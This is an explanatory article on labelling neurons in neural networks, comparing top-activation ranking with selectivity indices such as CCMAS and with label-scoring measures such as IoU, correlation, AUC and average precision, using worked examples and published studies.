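# Labelling neurons in neural networks: selectivity and contrast measures compared with ranking by top activation

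## What a neuron label claims and how top-activation ranking produces one

Neuron labelling attaches a word or short description to a single neuron in a neural network to state what it responds to. A neural network is a program built from layers of neurons, small computations that each take in many numbers and output one. Training, rather than a programmer, sets these computations, so the finished network has no description of what each neuron does. Labels are an attempt to supply one. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, used labels to find neurons that still responded to human faces after training on images with blurred faces. They also made an image classifier more robust by deleting neurons that responded to misleading text in the pictures.

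The usual way to label a neuron, called top-activation ranking, is to collect the inputs that activate it most and name what they have in common. This is quick and requires no prior guess about what the neuron does, but it can give a wrong label even when everyone who sees the inputs agrees on the label. Other methods measure how exclusively a neuron responds to one class, compare inputs that activate the neuron with similar ones that do not activate it, score a label on every input, or alter the neuron and observe the network's output.

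### Units, activations and probing datasets

Researchers label more than single neurons. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, use "unit" for any part of a network that gives one number per input, called the unit's activation. A neuron is already a unit. A channel in an image network gives a grid of numbers, one for each region of the picture, and can be treated as a unit by averaging the grid. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a unit has an activation at every token. For a longer passage, researchers combine the token activations into one number, for instance by taking the highest.

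To label a unit, researchers record its activations on a set of inputs called a probing dataset. The dataset limits which labels they can find. If a unit responds to accordions and the dataset has none, sorting the inputs by activation will not produce the right label.

For Oikarinen and colleagues, a label is a human-readable approximation of the function from input to activation. It should indicate which inputs activate the unit strongly and which do not. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, define a label more strictly, as the claim that the unit activates on all texts that fit the label and only on those. A unit can meet either condition without meeting the other.

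Labelling a given unit is also a different task from finding the units for a given concept, and an answer to one may not answer the other. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, call these tasks "concept search" and "neuron search" respectively. Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024), in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, found three units in a scene classifier that each activated on more than 94% of skyscraper photos. Someone looking for skyscraper units would rightly pick all three. But each also activated on more than half of the photos without a skyscraper, so "skyscraper" is a poor description of what any of them responds to.

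### The ranking procedure

Top-activation ranking has four steps:

1. Run the network on every input in the probing dataset and record the unit's activation for each.
2. Sort the inputs from the highest activation to the lowest.
3. Keep the top *k* inputs and discard the rest.
4. Name what the remaining inputs share.

The number *k* is usually small. In an early study of language networks described by Sajjad and colleagues, researchers took the 20 five-word contexts that most activated each neuron and identified the common concept by hand. Language models now do most of this labelling. *Circuit Insights* (2025) describes a widely used format in which the labelling model receives passages as pairs of token and activation, with the activations rescaled from 0 to 10. Earlier work suggested that using more than 5 to 10 top passages brings little improvement. A variant called MaxAct\* samples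 15 passages from the 1,000 highest activations, which adds variety but still excludes all lower activations.

Researchers still use this procedure. *AnyBottle* (2026) gives its labelling model a summary of a neuron's top four images, followed by the results of further experiments. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) choose neurons for safety work partly by their top-activating passages.

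### How the naming step became automatic

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) automated the labelling of units with a fixed vocabulary of 1,197 concepts. They assembled Broden, an image collection with labels for objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours, most of them marked pixel by pixel. For each unit, they set a threshold that only the top 0.5% of its activations across all image locations exceeded, and measured how well the regions above the threshold overlapped with the regions showing each concept. Their score, intersection over union (IoU), is the area the two have in common divided by the total area they cover. A unit counted as a detector for a concept if its IoU exceeded 0.04. If several concepts passed, they kept the highest-scoring one.

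This procedure uses far more of the data than a handful of top images, but the human check on it used only 15 images. Raters saw them with the most strongly activating regions highlighted and judged whether a phrase described most of them. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an image classifier, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels for interpretable units, compared with 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% of the automatic labels and 82% of the human ones. The automatic labels did worse there partly because Broden had too few words for simple colours and textures.

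*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that the IoU threshold of 0.04 is very low and has no stated justification. Even the best example units in the original work reach an IoU of only about 30%. Bau and colleagues had reported that other thresholds change the number of detectors but leave the ordering of networks stable. That is a fair defence of comparisons between networks, but it helps less in judging whether a particular unit's label is right.

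Hernandez and colleagues replaced the fixed vocabulary with free text. Their system, MILAN, represents a unit by its top 15 images, with the regions above the 99th percentile of its activations highlighted. Writing $E$ for this set of regions, MILAN looks for the description $d$ with the highest value of

$$\log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d).$$

The first term is high when a person would be likely to describe those regions with $d$. The second lowers the score of phrases that people use for almost any unit. The weight $\lambda$, which the team set to 0.2, controls the size of this reduction. Two models, trained on about 60,000 descriptions of top regions written by crowd workers, estimate the probabilities.

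MILAN's descriptions agreed with the human ones better than Network Dissection's labels did (0.38 against 0.24 on a measure of text similarity) for units from a version of AlexNet that MILAN had not been trained on. But the crowd workers had seen only the top regions. If those regions misrepresent a unit, a person and a program can agree on the same wrong label. Hernandez and colleagues present the comparison as a sanity check, not as direct evidence of reliability. *CoSy* (2024) adds that MILAN's need for this annotated collection limits its use on tasks the collection doesn't cover.

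Image-text embedding models reduced the need for such collections. Models such as CLIP and SigLIP turn images and texts into vectors and are trained to place an image near its description (*Can neurons speak?*, 2026). The closeness of the two vectors estimates how well a phrase fits an image, without human annotation. *LINE* (2026) lists several methods that use CLIP this way to match a unit's top images against a large, open vocabulary.

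### A worked example: dogs on grass

Suppose a probing dataset contains seven photos and a unit gives the activations below. In the last two columns, 1 means the photo shows the concept and 0 means it does not.

| Photo | Activation | Dog | Grass |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Dog on grass | 9.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dog on grass | 8.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Dog on grass | 8.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Bare grass | 5.9 | 0 | 1 |
| Bare grass | 5.5 | 0 | 1 |
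| Dog indoors | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| Dog indoors | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |

With *k* = 3, ranking keeps the three photos of dogs on grass, which the labels "dog" and "grass" fit equally well. The other four photos show that "grass" is a much better label, because bare grass activates the unit at well over half its maximum, while a dog indoors barely activates it.

The label "grass" may still be incomplete, because the photos with dogs score about three points higher than those of grass alone. A dog may add to the response, or those lawns may happen to be greener, and seven photos are too few to tell which. Hernandez and colleagues describe a real neuron that activates on grass near animals but not on grass without them. Its top images could look just like the three here, but "grass" would be too broad a label for it.

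Later measures use two vectors that also appear in the table. The activation vector lists the unit's activation on each input, here (9.1, 8.7, 8.2, 5.9, 5.5, 0.3, 0.2). A concept vector records whether each input shows a concept. For "dog" it is (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1), and for "grass" it is (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0). In practice, the concept vector's entries come from human raters, an annotated dataset or a model, and can be fractions, such as the proportion of raters who saw the concept.

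To compare the vectors by counting, one picks a threshold and calls an input active if its activation exceeds it. Two shares follow:

$$P(\text{concept} \mid \text{active}) = \frac{\text{number of active inputs that show the concept}}{\text{number of active inputs}}$$

$$P(\text{active} \mid \text{concept}) = \frac{\text{number of active inputs that show the concept}}{\text{number of inputs that show the concept}}$$

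With a threshold of 5, the first five photos are active. All five show grass, and no photo of grass is inactive, so both shares are 1 for "grass". For "dog", three of the five active photos show a dog and three of the five dog photos are active, so both shares are 0.6.

With a threshold of 8, only the top three photos are active, and the two labels tie again. For both labels, P(concept | active) is 1 and P(active | concept) is 0.6. The bare lawns now count as inactive, even though their activations are about twenty times higher than those of the dogs indoors, which also count as inactive. A strict threshold can discard the same information that ranking does.

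Oikarinen and colleagues show that asking raters whether a label fits the most activating inputs measures only P(concept | active), the share of activating inputs that contain the concept. A vague label can therefore score perfectly. If a neuron's top three photos all show animals outdoors, "animal", "outdoors" and "photograph" would each score 1.

### Why "precision" and "recall" are unsafe names

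Papers call these two shares precision and recall, but they disagree about which is which. Huang and colleagues and Oikarinen and colleagues treat the label as a prediction of the unit's activation, so recall is P(concept | active) and precision is P(active | concept). Dalal and colleagues, and Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) in *A is for Absorption*, treat the unit as a detector of the concept, which reverses the names. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) likewise gives a unit a "recall" of 70% for activating on 7 of 10 inputs that show its concept. Both conventions are consistent, but a "recall" from one group can't be compared directly with a "recall" from the other.

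Dalal and colleagues report the share of inputs *without* the concept that activate the unit, and interpret it as the chance that a detection is wrong. This is a mistake when the concept is rare. Their "buffet" unit activates on 84% of buffet photos and 33% of other photos. Suppose that 10 photos in 1,000 show a buffet. The unit would then activate on about 8 of those and about 324 of the rest, so P(concept | active) would be about 2.5%. This probability depends on how common the concept is in the probing dataset.

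### What the top inputs leave out

Incidental features cause errors like the one in the dog example. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) describes a neuron that responds to cartons but is labelled "cat" because cats often sit in cartons. Another responds to spiderwebs but is labelled "spider". Showing more top images does not necessarily help, since the additional images may also contain cats.

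A unit's weaker activations can also come from inputs unlike any at the top of the list. If a unit is active on 1% of a million images, a label based on 15 of those active images uses only 0.15% of them. This matters most for a polysemantic unit, one that responds to several unrelated concepts. The best-known example, revisited in Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If the cats in a probing dataset activated it more strongly than the cars, ranking would return only cats. Even when the top inputs show both concepts, the label can omit one. MILAN missed the cupcakes in a neuron that human annotators had described as "dog faces and cupcakes". *NeuronScope* (2026) argues that forcing a single description onto such a neuron produces vague generalisations.

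Researchers disagree about how common polysemantic neurons are. The leading explanation has been superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Cammarata argued in October 2026 that the field had misread its classic examples and that most neurons are understandable. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts to a language model's output at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This finding concerns single occasions. A neuron can still activate for unrelated reasons on different occasions, and a label for its inputs has to cover them all. How much the weaker activations matter to the model's output is a separate question.

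Polysemantic neurons are the main reason many researchers label the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead. An SAE is a second network that represents a layer's activations as a combination of a few features out of many, often tens of thousands. It is trained to reconstruct the original activations accurately while keeping most features at zero. Ideally, each feature then stands for one concept.

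SAE features can stay inactive on inputs that plainly show their concept. Chanin and colleagues studied a feature in an SAE for the language model Gemma 2 2B that appeared to respond to words starting with S. It activated on most such words but not on "short". The SAE had a separate feature for "short", which had come to represent the word's first letter as well. SAE training encourages this because it rewards using fewer active features. Chanin and colleagues call this absorption and found it in every language-model SAE they tested. *SAEBench* (2025) describes how such a feature might activate on 95% of words starting with S but not on an arbitrary 5%.

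Ordinary neurons can also fail to activate on inputs that fit their labels. Huang and colleagues found that a neuron in GPT-2 XL labelled "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" in one test sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. The top inputs for such a unit may all fit the label, so to find the exceptions, a researcher has to start from inputs that show the concept and check whether the unit activates on them.

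## Measuring how exclusively a neuron responds to one class

Image classification datasets make it easy to check how exclusively a unit responds to one class, because each photo is already labelled with its class. A researcher can run every photo through the network and compare the unit's activations on one class with its activations on all the others. Several indices summarise this comparison as a single number. Their results often conflict, and two popular indices can give a nearly perfect score to a unit that is inactive on most photos in the class.

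### The indices

The best-known index is class-conditional mean activity selectivity (CCMAS). Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted it from indices that neuroscientists use for brain cells. It starts from the unit's mean activation on each class. If $\mu_{\max}$ is the highest of these means and $\mu_{-\max}$ is the mean over all other classes, then

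$$\text{CCMAS} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}.$$

The index is 0 when every class has the same mean activation and 1 when the unit activates on only one class. At 0.5, the top class's mean is three times that of the rest, and at 0.9 it is nineteen times.

This range holds only if activations are never negative. Networks that use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, meet this condition. Many language models instead use GELU, which can output small negative values. If the class mean is 1 and the mean for the rest is −0.2, the formula gives 1.5, which has no meaningful interpretation.

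A second approach is to calculate what share of the *k* inputs that most activate a neuron come from one class. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) introduced a version in which raters judged the 60 images that most activated each unit. The researchers called this share "precision" and counted a unit as an object detector if its precision exceeded 75%. This precision is P(concept | active) with only the top 60 images counted as active.

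Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, refine this idea by weighting each top image by its activation. They find the smallest number of classes, $M$, that together account for a fixed share of the total activation on the top $N$ images, and score the unit $(N-M)/(N-1)$. The method also lists those $M$ classes, which is useful when a unit responds to several. But it still uses only the top-ranked images.

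Localist selectivity is a much stricter standard. A unit is localist for a class if every image of the class activates it more than any image outside the class does. Top-class selectivity is the share of the class's images that activate the unit more than every image outside the class does, so a localist unit scores 100%.

The most recent of these indices comes from Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026), in *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, and works for any known grouping of inputs into clusters. It uses activation energy, which is the mean of the squared activations. For a unit with activation $h$ and $K$ clusters, the share belonging to cluster $c$ is

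$$M_c = \frac{\mathbb{E}[h^2 \mid c]}{\sum_{r=1}^{K} \mathbb{E}[h^2 \mid r]}.$$

A unit that responds equally to all clusters scores $1/K$, and one that responds to a single cluster scores 1.

### A unit that scores 0.96 and misses 95% of its class

Suppose a dataset has ten classes of 100 images each. Five images from one class activate a unit at 20, and the other 95 leave it at 0. Of the 900 images in the other classes, 18 activate it at 1, two from each class, and the rest leave it at 0. The class mean is 5 × 20 / 100 = 1 and the mean of the rest is 18 / 900 = 0.02, so

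$$\text{CCMAS} = \frac{1 - 0.02}{1 + 0.02} \approx 0.96.$$

The five images that activate the unit most also all belong to the class. But the unit activates on only 5% of the class, so anyone who used it to find images of that class would miss 95% of them.

This unit, A, is clearly a worse detector than a unit B that activates at 1 on all 100 images of the class and on the same 18 images from outside it.

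| Measure | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---:|---:|
| CCMAS | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Share of the top 5 from the class | 100% | undefined (118 images tie) |
| Share of activation energy from the class | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| Localist | no | no |
| Top-class selectivity | 5% | 0% |
| Share of the class that activates the unit | 5% | 100% |
| Share of other images that activate the unit | 2% | 2% |

CCMAS is the same for both units because a class mean of 1 can come from a few strong activations or many weak ones. The energy share is higher for A because squaring gives more weight to the five strong activations. Top-class selectivity also ranks A above B. The 18 images from outside the class activate B as strongly as the class images do, so no class image ranks above all of them. Only the last two rows show what each unit would be useful for.

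### The AlexNet comparison

Real units show the same disagreement. Gale, Blything and colleagues (2019), in *Selectivity metrics provide misleading estimates of the selectivity of single units*, calculated four of these indices for the same units in AlexNet. They sampled 233 units from the last convolutional layer (conv5) and 4,977 from the two fully connected layers after it (fc6 and fc7), and used the 721,536 ImageNet photos that the network classified correctly. For the top-*k* share, they took the 100 images that activated each unit most and used ImageNet's class names instead of raters.

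They found no localist units in these hidden layers. The averages for the other indices were far apart:

| Layer | Top-class selectivity | Share of top 100 from one class | CCMAS, highest class | CCMAS, second-highest class |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| conv5 | under 0.25% | 9.6% | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| fc6 | under 0.25% | 12.1% | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| fc7 | under 0.25% | 15.4% | 0.85 | 0.83 |

The last column is the strongest evidence against CCMAS. If a high score meant that a unit responded to only one class, the second-highest class would score much lower. But one fc7 unit scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, so its mean activation for each class was more than nine times its mean for all other photos. Its top 100 images suggested a third label, orangutan, because 14% of them showed orangutans. Several classes can score highly because, with a thousand classes, a strong response to one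 extra class hardly changes the average of the rest.

A high top-*k* share can mislead too. For the fc6 unit with the highest share, 95 of the top 100 images were monarch butterflies, so it would qualify as a butterfly detector under the 75% rule. But the most common activation for a monarch butterfly was zero, and the butterflies' activations covered the unit's whole range. Gale and colleagues concluded that "butterfly detector" was a misleading label. However, only 5.8% of the butterfly photos had an activation of exactly zero, so most of them activated the unit to some degree. The stronger objection to the label is that under 5% of them activated the unit more than every photo from the other classes did.

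That standard can be too strict. A goldfinch unit in AlexNet's output layer, read before the final step that converts scores into probabilities, had a top-class selectivity of only 8.4%. Almost all goldfinch photos activated it more than most other photos did, but a few photos from other classes activated it strongly enough to lower the measure. Gale and colleagues also constructed an example in which CCMAS is too low. The unit in their example activates strongly on every image and slightly more strongly on every image of one class, so it separates that class perfectly, but its CCMAS is only 0.06.

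A follow-up paper, *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020), used measures from signal detection. The hit rate is P(active | concept) at a given threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the share of images without the concept whose activations exceed that threshold. Informedness is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, and a unit is summarised by its maximum informedness over all thresholds. This maximum is 0.05 for unit A above and 0.98 for unit B, which matches their usefulness.

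By these measures, AlexNet's most selective units had low hit rates, high false-alarm rates or both. So did units that Network Dissection had identified as object detectors in two other image networks, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. Gale and colleagues concluded that such networks do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers.

That conclusion depends on what counts as an object. When people looked at synthetic images generated to activate one conv5 unit, they all saw dogs, but the class with the highest top-class selectivity was "flat-coated retriever". ImageNet divides dogs into about 120 breeds. A unit that responded equally to every dog and to nothing else would have a top-class selectivity of zero, because other breeds would activate it just as strongly. Its CCMAS would be about 0.79 for every breed. A class index can therefore miss a good label that is broader than any class. A close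 second-highest score may be a sign of such a label, although a broader label can hardly explain a unit that responds to both maypoles and chainsaws.

### Whether face-selectivity indices agree

Researchers who look for face units face a similar choice of index. In 2025, Lado and Dobs, in *Selective Is Selective, or Not?*, compared four on a VGG-16 network trained to recognise both faces and objects:

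- a face-selectivity index with the same form as CCMAS, with a cutoff of 0.3, which requires roughly twice the response to faces
- d-prime, the difference between the mean responses to faces and to other images in units of their spread, with a cutoff of 0.65
- a Wilcoxon test, which compares the ranks of the activations
- a set of t-tests that compare faces with each other category in turn.

The number of units classed as face-selective depended heavily on the index. For single positions in the image, it was up to 20% of units with the face-selectivity index and at most 3% with the other three. When Lado and Dobs combined all positions of a channel into one number, d-prime gave the highest share, up to 35% of channels. Averaging the positions gave fewer face-selective channels than taking the maximum.

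They then removed channels to see which ones the network needed to recognise faces. The face-selectivity index came closest to the resulting ranking, but the correlation was only 0.29 in absolute value. The other three indices ranked channels similarly to one another but differently from both the face-selectivity index and the removal test.

A simple classifier could tell 100 people apart about equally well from 96 channels chosen using any of the indices. This does not show that the indices are equally good for selecting face units, because information about identity may be spread over many channels. From the middle layers onward, the indices agreed more in the trained network than in an untrained one, but this agreement is weak evidence for any single unit's label. The test also covered only faces and one type of network.

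### Whether selective units matter more to the network

In 2018, Morcos and colleagues tested whether highly selective units matter most to a network's performance, as many researchers had assumed. They used ablation, which means setting a unit's activation to zero and measuring how much worse the network performs. They tested a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 (a set of small photos in ten classes), and a 50-layer network for ImageNet.

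CCMAS poorly predicted how much damage removing a unit would do. Its correlation with a unit's importance was 0.095 in the digit network and −0.428 in the CIFAR-10 network, where removing less selective units tended to do more harm. Early layers accounted for most of that negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. In the ImageNet network, removing selective units was no more harmful than removing others.

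Gale and colleagues suggested that the faults of CCMAS might explain these results. This is plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Morcos and colleagues had obtained similar results when they repeated the experiments with mutual information, a measure of how much a unit's activation reveals about an image's class. Unlike CCMAS, mutual information does not focus on a unit's top class, and it can be high for a unit that responds to several classes.

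Other replies concerned how to measure the damage from removing a unit. Bolei Zhou and colleagues found in 2018 that removing a selective unit could lower accuracy on some classes and raise it on others, leaving overall accuracy unchanged. The class with reduced accuracy was not always the one the unit appeared selective for. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) reports that selectivity correlated only weakly (about 0.22 in magnitude) with the largest accuracy drop for any single class. Some highly selective units were critical for one class, but many were unimportant.

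Removing one unit at a time can also hide the importance of information that several units carry, because removing any one of them does little harm. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that Amjad and colleagues confirmed the 2018 result for single units, but that selectivity appeared to be mildly beneficial when they removed many units together.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, avoided ablation by changing selectivity during training. They added a term to the quantity that training minimises:

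$$\text{loss} = \text{classification error} - \alpha \times \text{mean CCMAS}.$$

A negative $\alpha$ penalises selective units and a positive one rewards them. In an 18-layer network trained on Tiny ImageNet, setting $\alpha$ to −1 lowered mean selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. At a selectivity of 0.12, accuracy was about the same as without the penalty, and below 0.10 it fell. A 20-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 lost only about 2 percentage points of accuracy when its selectivity dropped nearly to zero. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy even at the smallest positive $\alpha$ tested.

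The penalty might have moved selectivity from single units into combinations of units instead of removing it. To check this, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective combinations and found that those had also become less selective.

These experiments show that image classifiers can work well without class-selective units, but not that they can work well without units that respond to simpler features. In a 2018 study by Ukita that Leavitt and Morcos describe, removing units selective for the orientation of edges hurt accuracy more than removing less selective ones. The evidence from language models was mixed. Dalvi and colleagues found that units selective for linguistic features mattered more, while removing a well-known "sentiment neuron" had unclear effects.

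The most informative later reply, *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023), tracked a ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, through 90 epochs, or passes over ImageNet. Class selectivity rose sharply in all layers during the first epoch. It then fell quickly in the early and middle layers but stayed high in the last group of layers.

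Strongly penalizing selectivity in the early and middle layers clearly harmed accuracy if the penalty applied from the start of training, but the network did almost as well as without it if the penalty began after one epoch or later. Ranadive and colleagues suggest that selective units serve as crude shortcuts at first and then remain as leftovers, though they did not establish why the network needs them. After training, removing the most selective units did more harm than removing random ones in the last group of layers, but less in the earlier layers.

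So the interpretation of a selective unit depends on its layer. A high score near the output makes it more likely that the network uses the unit to choose a class, while a high score in the middle of the network may be left over from early training.

### How selectivity changes with training and model size

In 2026, Abedsoltan and colleagues studied when specialised units form. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 4,096 units on synthetic data in which each cluster of inputs followed its own rule. They called a unit specialised if its incoming weights lined up closely with the directions that define one cluster and its rule. They proved that, in a simplified setting with very small starting weights, every unit becomes specialised early in training.

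A unit whose weights aligned with one cluster could still activate on others. With 25 clusters and GELU units, 78% of the units that contributed to the output were specialised, but on average only 44% of a specialised unit's activation energy came from its own cluster. Equal activation on all clusters would give 4%. With ReGLU, which multiplies two signals inside each unit, 44% of contributing units were specialised, and their average energy share was 95%. The choice of activation function can change how exclusive units are, at least on such simple data, and a label inferred from a unit's weights still needs checking against its activations.

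Selectivity for simple features also appears early in training in larger networks. *IRIS* (2026) tracked selectivity for edge orientation while training OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, a large image-text model. The early layers were the most selective and reached their final level very soon, while deep layers kept losing selectivity.

Whether units become more selective in bigger models depends on which units you count. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, studied "Rosetta neurons", units with similar activation patterns in independently trained models. To find them, they gave two models the same inputs and kept pairs in which each unit correlated more with its partner than with any other unit in the partner's model. They studied language models of up to 30 billion parameters and vision models of up to 5 billion.

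The number of shared units grew roughly as the total number of units raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. With an exponent of 0.6, a model with ten times as many units would have about four times as many shared units, so the shared fraction would fall to about 40% of its previous value. The shared units became more selective as models grew. The other units were weakly selective at every size in the language models and became less selective with size in the vision models.

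These trends rest on indirect measures of selectivity. For language models, Dravid and colleagues measured how much a unit's output weights favoured a small set of words. This measure concerns the unit's effect on the output more than the inputs that activate it. For vision models, they asked GPT-5.4 whether a unit's top 20 images showed one coherent feature. Like ranking by top activation, this test ignores weaker activations.

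In a much more demanding experiment, they used the activations of a single shared unit from the language model Pythia-6.9B, which seemed to respond to JavaScript, to pick JavaScript functions out of a collection of code in several programming languages. The unit's F1 score, which is high only when both P(concept | active) and P(active | concept) are high, was 0.98. A unit outside the shared group that also activated on JavaScript text scored 0.09, barely above the 0.06 of a random selection. JavaScript examples that activated each unit would have supported the same label for both.

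### Which index to use and what to report with it

CCMAS is useful for a first pass over thousands of units because it uses all the images and needs no threshold. It is best to list the second-highest class and its score next to the first. If the two scores are close, the unit may respond to a broader concept or to several unrelated ones, and looking at the classes will often show which. For units with negative activations, the energy share stays between 0 and 1, but squaring makes a strongly negative activation count as a response.

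A top-*k* share fairly describes a unit's strongest activations if the value of *k* is stated, but it can't support a claim about the whole class. A claim that a unit detects a class needs at least the hit rate and the false-alarm rate at a stated threshold. Choosing the best threshold and the best of a thousand classes on the same images used to calculate these rates will overstate how well the unit detects the class, so it is safer to choose them on half of the images and calculate the rates on the other half. P(concept | active) and the frequency of the class in the dataset should accompany these rates. AUC and average precision, covered in the next section, don't require a threshold.

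Localist and top-class selectivity are appropriate only for the claim that nothing outside the class activates a unit as strongly. A single mislabelled photo can ruin either score. Gale and colleagues also used a less strict measure, the share of the class that a unit can pick out when at least 95% of the images it selects belong to that class.

These indices are little help in ranking units already chosen for being selective. Bocini (2025), in *Beyond Anecdotal Evidence*, examined ten such units in the image-text model CLIP. Their selectivity scores were all close to 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.0002. The units still differed in their effect on the model's output, their stability when the images changed slightly and how well people could recognise the concept, but ten units are too few for general conclusions.

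A histogram of activations for the class and for everything else would make most of the problems above easy to see. If there is no room for one, a sentence can give much of the same information. For unit A, it might read, "Unit A has a CCMAS of 0.96, it is active on 5% of the class and 2% of other images, and 5 of the 23 images that activate it belong to the class."

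## Scoring a candidate label on every input

Class indices work only for classes that the dataset marks. Testing any other label requires judging whether it fits each input. These judgements form the concept vector, and a score measures how well that vector matches the unit's activation vector. A researcher can score thousands of candidate labels this way and keep the best one, or check a single label from another source. The check should be run on inputs that were not used to produce the label.

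The choice of score matters. Oikarinen and colleagues fitted evaluations from 19 studies into this scheme and compared 18 measures. Only five reliably gave a lower score when the team damaged a correct concept vector.

### Overlap between the active inputs and the label

Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the problem with six photos: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A unit activates on the first three, so its correct label is "pet". Four candidate labels score as follows:

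| Label | $P(\text{concept} \mid \text{active})$ | $P(\text{active} \mid \text{concept})$ | IoU |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

"Animal" gets a perfect P(concept | active), because every photo that activates the unit shows an animal. "Dog" and "cat" get a perfect P(active | concept), because every photo of a dog or cat activates it. Of the three measures, only IoU ranks "pet" above the other labels.

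Network Dissection calculates IoU over image regions, but the same formula works for whole inputs. If $N_a$ inputs are active, $N_c$ show the concept and $N_{ac}$ do both, then

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{N_{ac}}{N_a + N_c - N_{ac}}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2N_{ac}}{N_a + N_c}.$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of the two shares. It also equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so F1 and IoU always rank labels in the same order. For "dog", an IoU of 0.67 corresponds to an F1 of 0.8.

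Both need a threshold for counting an input as active. For the seven photos of dogs and grass in the first section, a threshold of 5 gives "grass" an IoU of 1 and "dog" an IoU of 0.43, while a threshold of 8 gives both labels 0.6.

### Measures that use the size of the activations

Mean activation difference is the unit's mean activation on inputs that show the concept minus its mean on the rest, so it needs no threshold for the unit. For the same seven photos, it is 7.23 for "grass" and −0.4 for "dog".

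Pearson correlation measures how closely two lists of numbers rise and fall together. With activations $a_i$ and concept values $c_i$ on $n$ inputs, means $\bar a$ and $\bar c$, and standard deviations $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_c$,

$$r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{(a_i-\bar a)(c_i-\bar c)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_c}.$$

It is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for no linear relationship. "Grass" scores 0.93 and "dog" −0.05.

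The two measures are closely related. If the concept vector contains only zeros and ones, and a share $p$ of the inputs show the concept, then

$$r = \text{mean activation difference} \times \frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{\sigma_a}.$$

For a given unit, $\sigma_a$ is the same for every label, so the two measures can rank labels differently only because of the factor $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which shrinks as a concept becomes rarer. Suppose a unit responds equally to all dogs. The mean activation difference will be almost as high for "poodle" as for "dog", but the correlation will be much lower for "poodle" because most of the unit's activity comes from other dogs.

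Cosine similarity is correlation without first subtracting the means, so it is sensitive to a unit's baseline. Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to every activation of units in a bird classifier. This does not change the order of inputs by activation, yet cosine similarity's score on a test of matching units to their correct labels fell from 0.90 to 0.04. The other measures' scores did not change.

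### AUC, INVERT and rare concepts

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, depends only on the order of the activations. It considers every pair of one input that shows the concept and one that does not:

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{\text{pairs in which the input with the concept has the higher activation}}{\text{all such pairs}}.$$

An AUC of 1 means that every input with the concept activates the unit more than every input without it, and 0.5 is chance level. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) introduces INVERT, a labelling method based on this measure. INVERT picks the label with the highest AUC, and a label can combine concepts with AND, OR and NOT. It needs only a list of which images show which concepts, whereas Network Dissection also needs the concepts outlined in each image.

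AUC can be nearly perfect for a label that is much too narrow. Suppose a probing dataset has 10,000 images, the 100 that most activate a unit are the only ones that show dogs, and every tenth dog in the ranking is a poodle. The correct label is "dog", but "poodle" has an AUC of 0.995. AUC compares each poodle with each of the other images, and nearly all of those are images without dogs, which rank below all ten poodles. Another dog outranks the poodle in only 495 of the 99,900 pairs.

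The error shows up in average precision, also called the area under the precision-recall curve or AUPRC. To calculate it, we go down the ranking and, at each poodle, find the share of images so far that are poodles. We then average these shares. The first poodle is in tenth place, so the share is 1/10. The second is in twentieth place, so the share is 2/20, and so on. The average is 0.10. "Dog" scores 1 on both measures.

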